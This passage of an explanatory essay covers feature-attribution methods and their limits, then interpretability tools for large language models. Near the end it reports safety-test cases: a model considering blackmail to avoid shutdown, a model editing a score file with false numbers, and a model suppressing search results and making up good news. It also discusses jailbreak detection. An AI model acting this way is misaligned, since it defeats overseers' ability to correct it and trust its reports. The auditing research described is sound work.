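If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.50 to 0.70, and debts then lower it to 0.40, so income gets +0.20 and debts get −0.30. If debts come first, they lower the score from 0.50 to 0.30, and income then raises it to 0.40, so debts get −0.20 and income gets +0.10. The averages are +0.15 for income and −0.25 for debts. Each average includes half of the missing 0.10, and together they add up to −0.10, the full drop from 0.50 to 0.40.

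For any number of features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out feature *i*. *F* is the set of all features, *v*(*S*) is the average score when the model has only the facts in *S*, and the fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so in practice the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

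Much of SHAP's authority comes from a theorem. Lundberg and Lee list three properties that an attribution should have. The shares should add up to the score (counting the starting average), an absent feature should get nothing, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share should not fall. They show that only Shapley values have all three. But the theorem takes *v* as given, so it determines how to divide 0.50, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.40 between income and debts without showing that those were the right numbers to use.

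### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses the model's gradients, which are the rates at which the score changes as each input changes. It suits neural networks because software can calculate their gradients. The simplest attribution would be the gradient at the applicant's own values, but this can be badly wrong when the score has levelled off. If her debts are so large that another thousand makes no difference to the score, the gradient for debts is zero, even though her debts caused her rejection.

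The engineer therefore chooses a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image or a made-up average applicant. The software moves in small steps along a straight line from the baseline to the real case, adds up the sensitivities on the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as

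IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

where *x* is the case, *x̄* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case.

Suppose the baseline applicant scores 0.50, and swapping in the refused applicant's income, debts or both gives 0.70, 0.30 and 0.40, as before. If the effect of income shrinks evenly along the path from +0.20 to +0.10, and that of debts grows evenly from −0.20 to −0.30, integrated gradients gives their averages, +0.15 and −0.25, which are the same as SHAP's values. But if the combination of income and debts starts to lower the score only near the end of the path, integrated gradients can give +0.17 and −0.27 even though the four scores are unchanged. SHAP's values would stay the same because they depend only on those four scores.

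The formula gives no credit to an input that equals its baseline value, because *x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ = 0. With a black baseline, black pixels in an image therefore get no credit, even if the model recognised a skin cancer by its black centre.

### One refusal, two comparisons

So far the hidden values have come from all applicants, but the engineer could just as reasonably take them from approved applicants only. That would change who the applicant is compared with, but not the model or the applicant.

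| Her facts that the model gets | Average score, other values from all applicants | Average score, other values from approved applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Income only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Debts only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **SHAP value of income** | **+0.15** | **−0.05** |
| **SHAP value of debts** | **−0.25** | **−0.35** |

When she is compared with approved applicants, her income lowers the score by 0.05 whether it comes first (0.80 to 0.75) or second (0.45 to 0.40). So her income helped her in one comparison and hurt her in the other.

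Both columns are correct. If a higher income raises the model's score, they suggest that she earns more than the typical applicant but slightly less than the typical borrower who got a loan. The first column explains why she scored lower than applicants in general, and the second explains why she scored lower than those who were approved. An applicant who has just been refused probably wants the second explanation, while an auditor who wants to know how the model treats applicants as a whole may prefer the first. Sending her "+0.15" without the comparison behind it would be wrong, because she would take it as a fact about her income.

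This could change what the lender writes to her, because American credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024, *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). Debts come first in both columns, but income could appear as a second reason only if the lender compares her with approved applicants.

After picking the group, the engineer must also choose how to average over it. The procedure above mixes her income with other people's debts at random, which creates combinations that may not exist, such as a student's income with a property developer's debts. The alternative is to average only over people who match her on the fact the model still has. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, note that the two procedures agree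 only when the features are independent.

Suppose a model reads income and ignores postcode, in a town where everyone in a given postcode earns the same. The average score is 0.50, and one applicant gets 0.40. Random mixing attributes −0.10 to her income and nothing to her postcode. Averaging over people who share her postcode attributes −0.05 to each, because her postcode reveals her income. To an engineer checking for discrimination, the model would then appear to penalise a postcode that it never uses. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second procedure, but one of their approximations assumes that features are independent, which turns it into random mixing.

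### How often the methods disagree in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

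Nearly all the data scientists thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured agreement on what the data scientists cared about, mainly which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. They compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets.

- On data about criminal defendants, with a neural network and seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for a number of defendants.
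- On data about 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features, the methods generally disagreed more.
- On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.
- On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed very well about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies, had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

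These figures measure disagreement, which is different from error. In a model whose score is a weighted sum of an applicant's features, the gradient for debts is the weight on debts, which is the same for every applicant. The SHAP value, if the features are independent, is that weight times the difference between the applicant's debts and the average. For an applicant with average debts, the gradient can be large while the SHAP value is zero. Both are correct, and the model is simple enough for anybody to read. So some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues counted is between methods that measure different things, and it would remain even if every model were transparent. But they also found that disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, which suggests that complexity adds to it.

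In a follow-up survey, they showed about two dozen researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When SHAP was one of the two methods, they chose it about two-thirds of the time. If the lender's staff choose the same way, the reason in the applicant's letter may depend on which method is popular. Someone acting in bad faith can also make a biased model look fair in the explanations that methods of this kind produce.

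### Scrambling the model

If an explanation is faithful to a model, wrecking the model should change the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two tests and applied them to saliency maps for image classifiers, which highlight the pixels a method rates as most important.

In the first test, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If a map looks the same for a normally trained network and one from either test, it can't show what the normally trained network learned.

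Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses a late layer of the network to highlight regions of the image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a photograph without using any model. An edge detector's maps also look sensible, because people expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline.

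A person could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map after several blocks of layers were randomized, because the formula multiplies the sensitivities by the image itself. Anyone who judged the map by eye would have taken it for an explanation of a working network. But the map's signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against "bird", stopped matching the original almost as soon as the randomization began. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients was close to zero once the last layer was random.

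Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defend some of the methods that did badly and make two good objections to the test. First, a method that returned random dots would get an excellent score, because it would produce a different map every time. Second, scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network as it was. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change higher up can make it affect the output, so a faithful map should still ignore it. Many networks also have connections that skip layers, and in one such network the outputs before and after scrambling a layer were still clearly correlated.

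They also tried a different test, which blurs parts of the picture and checks whether the score changes as the map predicts. Guided backpropagation beat both plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test, though it did worse than both in the scrambling test. The blurring test also has a weakness, because blurred pictures are unlike any the network has learned from.

Binder and colleagues show that researchers shouldn't use the scrambling test to rank methods. They don't dispute that an explanation should depend on what the model has learned, and their second objection is much weaker once every layer is random. The test then provides strong evidence against a method if the map stays the same, but only weak evidence for it if the map changes. Researchers still use the test this way. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to be easier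 to interpret and applies the test to the classifier's own maps.

### What an attribution cannot show about changes

The refused applicant wants to know what to do next. If the explanation assigns −0.25 to her debts, she will conclude that paying them off would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions such as SHAP and integrated gradients do not in general support that inference.

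The reason is clearest with a single feature. Suppose a model uses only income, the average score is 0.30 and the applicant gets 0.40. Any method whose attributions add up to the difference must give income +0.10, whether the score is rising, flat or falling around her income. If the model has picked up a cluster of bad borrowers who earn slightly more than she does, a pay rise would lower her score, but the attribution would still be +0.10. The attribution measures how far her score is from the average, not how it would change if she earned more.

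With more features, the theorem needs these conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the score minus the average baseline score.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the score is a sum of separate effects of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
- Some of the baseline's values lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
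- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the applicant with simple bends elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model with both. One model in which paying off debts helps and another in which it hurts can therefore give debts exactly the same share. A user who has only the attribution can't tell them apart. In the language of testing, let sensitivity be the guaranteed rate of correctly detecting "it hurts", and specificity the guaranteed rate of correctly recognising "it helps". For any rule based on the attribution,

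sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and a coin toss already reaches 1.

The theorem is about the worst case over all models in the family, but the lender has one particular model that came out of ordinary training, which may rarely produce such cases. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training networks on eight standard datasets, five of them tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They changed the inputs to see how the scores moved, then tested whether attributions could have predicted the changes. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. The choice of baseline made a difference for integrated gradients, but they saw no way to know the right one in advance. These results are much stronger evidence than the theorem alone, although the networks were small and the study covered only two kinds of question (which direction of change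 would help, and whether the score responds to a feature at all).

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which most methods describe correctly. It doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients either, and the gradient is provably reliable for very small changes. In the experiments, LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, though not on images. The theorem also doesn't make SHAP wrong as a way to divide the gap between a score and an average. SHAP meets the theorem's requirements, and its attributions can fail as a guide to changes because it meets them. Sarpong and Commey therefore misread the result when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

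### In defence of attributions

The best argument for these methods is that they have found real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the held-out posts right. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, a pattern nobody would expect to hold elsewhere. Finding a fault like this is useful even without knowing each word's exact share of the prediction or the one correct baseline.

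Critics' general argument against trusting post-hoc explanations seems hasty, because it treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. Afroogh and colleagues reason that if a simplified account of a black box were completely faithful, the black box would be an interpretable model and nobody would need the account, so a post-hoc explanation must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Chung and colleagues similarly argue that a complete explanation could replace the model. But "Giving the model her debts as well as her income lowered the average score from 0.70 to 0.40" is exactly true of the lender's model, even though it is far from a copy of that model. The more serious problem is that people read such statements as answers to questions they don't answer.

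### Proposed repairs

Sarpong and Commey hold that every attribution method makes assumptions, and want studies to disclose them. They identify five choices behind the results: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the case is compared with, which path leads from the baseline to the case, which altered copies count as nearby, and how credit passes back through the layers of a network. They offer a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. With these choices reported, the lender's two columns would carry different labels, and nobody would mistake the change in sign for a contradiction. The lender still wouldn't know which column to use, however. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two methods is correct usually has no answer, because it depends on which properties one prefers. That is fair if nobody has said what the explanation is for. But when the applicant asks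 what would happen if she paid off her debts, her question has a correct answer, and some methods will get it wrong.

Schuster and Boge's call for consistent explanations also has a less obvious half, which is that a method should give *different* explanations for different cases or different models. Writing *d* for the distance between two cases and *e* for the distance between their explanations, a method needs

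*d* < ε ⇒ *e* < δ and *d* > ε′ ⇒ *e* > δ′

with the four tolerances chosen to suit the context. They allow occasional exceptions to the second condition, because two very different applicants may both have failed on their debts. A method that sent everyone the same letter would satisfy the first condition perfectly and fail the second. So does guided backpropagation, whose maps for trained and random networks look alike. Only methods that pass alone should then be compared with each other, and only if they have the same goal.

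These are sensible minimum standards, but Schuster and Boge have not tested whether explanations that meet them are more often correct. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof gives a reason for doubt. It constructs models for which every complete and linear method assigns the feature in question the same share. SHAP and integrated gradients would therefore agree on the applicant's debts, but neither would show whether paying them off helps.

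The same doubt applies to a repair from *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*. That paper (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods disagree less about it. If this works by making the model simpler, the applicant gains. If it only teaches the model to produce matching attributions, the engineer loses a warning sign. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) changes what gets the credit instead. It argues that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features. For the loan, this would mean leaving the missing 0.10 with income and debts jointly, which is at least where it came from. (Building a model that people can read directly would avoid the problem altogether, if it predicts well enough.)

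Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether lower debts would help, the lender can lower the debts in the applicant's file and look at the score. The number of runs needed depends on how many features may matter in combination. Suppose the score can never move by more than the feature does, and the lender wants to detect a change of at least 1% in the score when a feature moves by up to 5%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect for a single feature about 92% of the time. For ten features together, they estimate that a success rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features. A lender can run a small model 20,000 times, and income and debts are obvious things to vary. With a photograph or a page of text, it is much less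 clear which changes to try.

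## Why is it so hard to see inside a large language model?

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring network with a large language model, which reads the applicant's file and writes a memo recommending refusal. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An attribution method can explain one of these choices, but the memo contains hundreds. If the file has 2,000 tokens and the memo has 400, there are about 880,000 pairs of a memo token and an earlier token that could have influenced it.

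Adding up the credit given to each word doesn't help much, because a lot of it goes to words the model wrote itself. The model may have written "refuse" because the memo's previous sentence calls her debts too high, and the engineer then has to ask why the model wrote that sentence.

Attribution can miss the important step even when the answer is a single word. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution might correctly credit "capital", "state" and "Dallas". But the model reaches "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas, and dividing credit among the words can't reveal that step because "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

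Researchers looked for such steps in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute between the question and the answer. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the computations inside a trained network. It began with image models. Amodei writes that between 2014 and 2020, researchers found single neurons (a neuron is one of the numbers in a layer) that responded to cars or wheels, and traced how the wheel neurons fed into the car neuron. In language models they found a few neurons as clear as these, but most responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

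### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for the jumble is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by making them share. Researchers call each concept a feature. (Attribution methods use the same word for inputs such as income, but here it means something the network represents internally.)

Take a tiny layer with two neurons, so that its activation is a point in a plane, and three features to represent: debt, cooking and computer code. Each gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart:

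- debt: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- code: (−0.5, −0.87)

When the network processes a passage about debt, the activation is the debt arrow. Later layers measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activation by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. The debt reading is correctly 1. The cooking reading is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the code reading is also −0.5, although the passage is about neither. Researchers call this error interference.

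A reading of −0.5 does little harm, because networks often apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. But when two features occur together, their readings are too low. A passage about a restaurant's debts gives (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87), so debt and cooking each read 0.5, half the correct value. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

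So the harm from sharing depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features occurs in 1% of passages, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 0.03% of passages, and the network can represent the third feature with almost no loss. If each occurred in half of all passages, two or more would occur together half the time, and sharing would do more harm than good.

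*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can learn, through ordinary training, to represent more features than they have dimensions. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

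Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so reading one picks up +0.31 of the next. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive overlap as the harmful kind, since it resembles a faint trace of a feature that isn't there, and ReLU lets it through. The toy networks can reduce it by adding a constant to each reading first. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives their equations as

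*x* = *Wf* and *f*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*x* + *b*)

where *f* holds the true strengths of the features, *W* the arrows, *x* the compressed activation, *b* the constants and *f*′ the readings. With arrows of length 1, setting *b* to −0.31 removes the false reading from a neighbour, but it also cuts the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. In a large model, sharing costs much less. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.01, so there is room for a great many features that barely disturb one another.

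An engineer who looks at the neurons one at a time can't reliably identify which features are present. In the three-feature example, the horizontal neuron gives 1 for debt and −0.5 for both cooking and code, so she can't tell from a value of −0.5 which of the two is present. The vertical neuron gives 0.87 for cooking, −0.87 for code, and 0 for debt, but it also gives 0 for cooking and code together and for a passage about none of the three. Neither neuron has a meaning of its own. The network represents all three features clearly, but as directions across both neurons, and the engineer doesn't know those directions.

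### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to find those directions. It has many more features than the layer has neurons, and it rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few of their arrows:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ) and *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

The first equation computes the strength of every feature, and the second rebuilds the activation from those strengths. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

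*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which charges for every bit of feature strength at a rate λ. (The arrows have a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the penalty with long arrows and tiny strengths.)

The three arrows in the plane show why the penalty is necessary. A passage about cooking gives the activation (−0.5, 0.87), which the autoencoder can rebuild exactly with cooking at strength 1 and the others at 0. But the three arrows add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount doesn't change the result. Debt 2, cooking 3 and code 2 would rebuild the activation just as well. The penalty is λ for the sparse description and 7λ for the other, so training favors the sparse one. That is the right choice if the network uses few features at a time, which is an assumption. The penalty also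 slightly lowers the strength the autoencoder finds. If *a* is the strength of cooking, the loss is (1 − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is lowest at *a* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.1, the strength is 0.95 instead of 1.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used the method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the architecture behind today's language models. Anthropic later found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most about 3% of them.

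To label a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, or have another language model do so. They can also amplify a feature and see how the output changes. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a label because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

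### Circuit tracing

A list of active features could include Dallas, Texas and Austin without showing that the model used one to get to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for finding these connections.

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which does further computation on each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts what an MLP will put out from what goes into the layer, and a feature in one layer can contribute to the predicted output of every later layer. Its loss has the same two parts:

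*L* = Σₗ ‖*ŷ*ₗ − *y*ₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(*c* ‖*W*ᵢ‖ *a*ᵢ)

Here *y*ₗ is the real output of the MLP in layer *l*, *ŷ*ₗ is the prediction, *a*ᵢ is the strength of a feature, *W*ᵢ contains the weights through which the feature affects later layers, and *c* is a constant. The tanh function levels off, so strengthening an already strong feature barely increases the penalty. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of the active features.

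To explain one answer, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder and run the prompt. They freeze the attention at the pattern it had in the original model, and add corrections wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. This removes most of the nonlinearity, so the effect of one feature on a later one is the earlier feature's strength times a fixed weight, and these effects add up to the later feature's total input. (SHAP had to split the joint effect of income and debts, but here there are no joint effects to split.) The result is a graph of features connected by arrows, which can number in the millions even for a short prompt. Software therefore prunes the graph, typically removing nine-tenths of the features while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

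In one case, the model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" by writing "DAG". The graph shows three main paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". They pass through features for writing each word's first letter and meet in features for writing "DAG".

Such a graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress a feature in the original model and check whether other features change as predicted. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72.

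### What the substitute leaves unexplained

When the substitute runs without corrections, its most likely next token matches the original's in only half of cases. That was the best result for an 18-layer research model, tested only on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so that easy predictions wouldn't inflate the score. The average reconstruction error was 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7%, even though the substitute had 30 million features.

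With the corrections, the substitute reproduces the original's answer exactly, but so would a useless substitute, because the corrections make up for whatever it gets wrong. They appear in the graphs as "error nodes", which influence other features but have no causes of their own. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malware disguised by erratic spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. Unusual inputs like this one are often what a safety auditor most wants to understand.

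Freezing the attention hides other steps. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that the graphs are "essentially useless" in many cases like this.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, which sometimes matter most. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that it suppresses when a question mentions a familiar name. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher needs to know why these features stayed off, but by default the graph shows only active features.

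Even a substitute that reconstructed every activation perfectly might use a different method from the original. When the researchers disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in fairly similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

All this concerns one prompt at a time. A regulator would want to know how the model treats loan applications in general, and superposition again makes this difficult. When features share neurons, some of the weights between those features are by-products of the sharing and do nothing useful in the computation. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider these weights a central obstacle to explaining a whole model, and say that avoiding them was the main reason for studying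 single prompts.

### One network, several explanations

Ameisen and colleagues also built a version with a separate transcoder for each layer. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", it produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating other Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. On average, its paths had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the layer-by-layer version. The same model and prompt can therefore yield two different graphs, and the shorter one is easier to read but may be less faithful to the model. In this example, it does not show a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, though the original model may contain one.

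The features researchers find also depend on the size of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries split concepts more finely. An engineer who checks whether the lender's model has a feature for "applicant's ethnicity" might therefore get different answers from a small dictionary and a large one.

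*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests autoencoders on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for around 71% of the variance. No list of true features exists for a real language model, and artificial data may be harder or easier than real data. But the result removes the main reason for assuming that an autoencoder with a low reconstruction error has found the features the network uses.

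The labels researchers give to a model's features can also be wrong. Addition is a rare task on which researchers can check a label completely, by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found they had misread several features. One they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5" actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect the problem to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal.

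Experiments on the original model can rule out some of these explanations, because if two graphs predict different effects from suppressing a feature, at least one of them is wrong. This is a reason to trust a tested path through a graph more than the whole graph.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked whether sparse autoencoders could be useful even if they hadn't found the true features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the practical task of detecting, from a model's activations, when a user wants help with something harmful. The test included kinds of jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that were not in the detectors' training data.

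The rival method was a linear probe, which is logistic regression on the activations. It needs examples labelled harmful or harmless, and it learns one weight per neuron. On the new jailbreaks, it scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time.

The best single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on new prompts of familiar kinds, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a detector built from a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the data. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of the performance gap.

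Some of the information was lost in the autoencoder's reconstructions. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on these instead of the original activations, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set. A reconstruction can apparently look nearly complete on ordinary data and still lack what a detector needs for unusual cases.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. A feature for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed the data, which presumably helped the linear probes too, and then gave autoencoder research a lower priority. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by researchers who had hoped autoencoders would win, describes a similar experience, in which early gains disappeared once the researchers looked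 hard for a strong simple method to compare against.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the team had actually tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about autoencoders in particular. Even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into human concepts, he argued, a detector built from a few of its features might not generalise much better than a linear probe. He is probably right that one loss to a linear probe is weak evidence about whether the features are real. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he had also changed his mind because of several other failed applications and known defects, and that the few successes seemed contrived or were all in discovery.

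Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), think both sets of results make sense. Autoencoders may be worse at acting on concepts people can already name and label, but better at finding concepts nobody had thought of. The question marks fit this explanation. The lender should train a probe if it suspects that its model uses ethnicity, but a probe won't help if the lender has no idea what might be wrong, because it wouldn't know what to label.

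### Auditing with internal evidence

Looking for an unknown fault is what an auditor does, and Anthropic tried it as an exercise. One team deliberately trained a fault into a model, and other teams had to find out what was wrong with it. According to Amodei, several teams succeeded, and some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. Marks, who worked on the exercise, later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning and needs no access to the model's internals, had proved a good alternative there. The exercise therefore shows that auditors can find a planted fault, but is weaker evidence that they need interpretability to do it. (An outside auditor without the training data couldn't search it.)

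Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take a different approach to internal evidence. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no dictionary of learned features. For an activation in the middle of a model, it estimates which words that activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. They measure how a small change in the activation *h* at layer *l* would change the final layer at the same token and all later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*ₗ. Then

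lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

where *W*ᵤ is the matrix with which the model normally turns its last layer into scores for words, norm rescales the activation, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, swaps produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. These swaps are the best evidence so far that researchers can read an intermediate step in a commercial model, although many of them failed.

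The lens covers a small part of the model. The combinations of word directions that Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space account for at most 10% of the variation in activations, but the J-space has an outsized effect on reasoning with hidden steps. When they split their representation of a hidden step into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%.

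But a lot of processing doesn't go through the J-space. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic states in its summary that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it too. So although a worrying word in the lens is a reason to investigate, finding none does little to rule out harmful behaviour.

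They used the lens on transcripts from Anthropic's safety tests. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had the means to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never tried to in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for a list of such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. Its output identified the scenario as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Part of its good behaviour therefore depended on representing the scenario as a test, which behavioural testing alone could hardly have established. Deleting directions puts the model in a state that normal use may never produce, so the 7% does not estimate how often it would attempt blackmail in a real office.

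Other cases come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. Anyone reading the transcript could see the edit, so the lens mainly adds evidence about whether the edit was a mistake.

The lens adds more in a test of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic also discussed in the model's system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model. The auditor gave the model fake search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left them out of its answer and made up good news. Someone reading only the text might think the model had overlooked the results, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was processing them.

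Most of these experiments used Anthropic's models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. But the method is public, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on an open model.

### Three views of the programme

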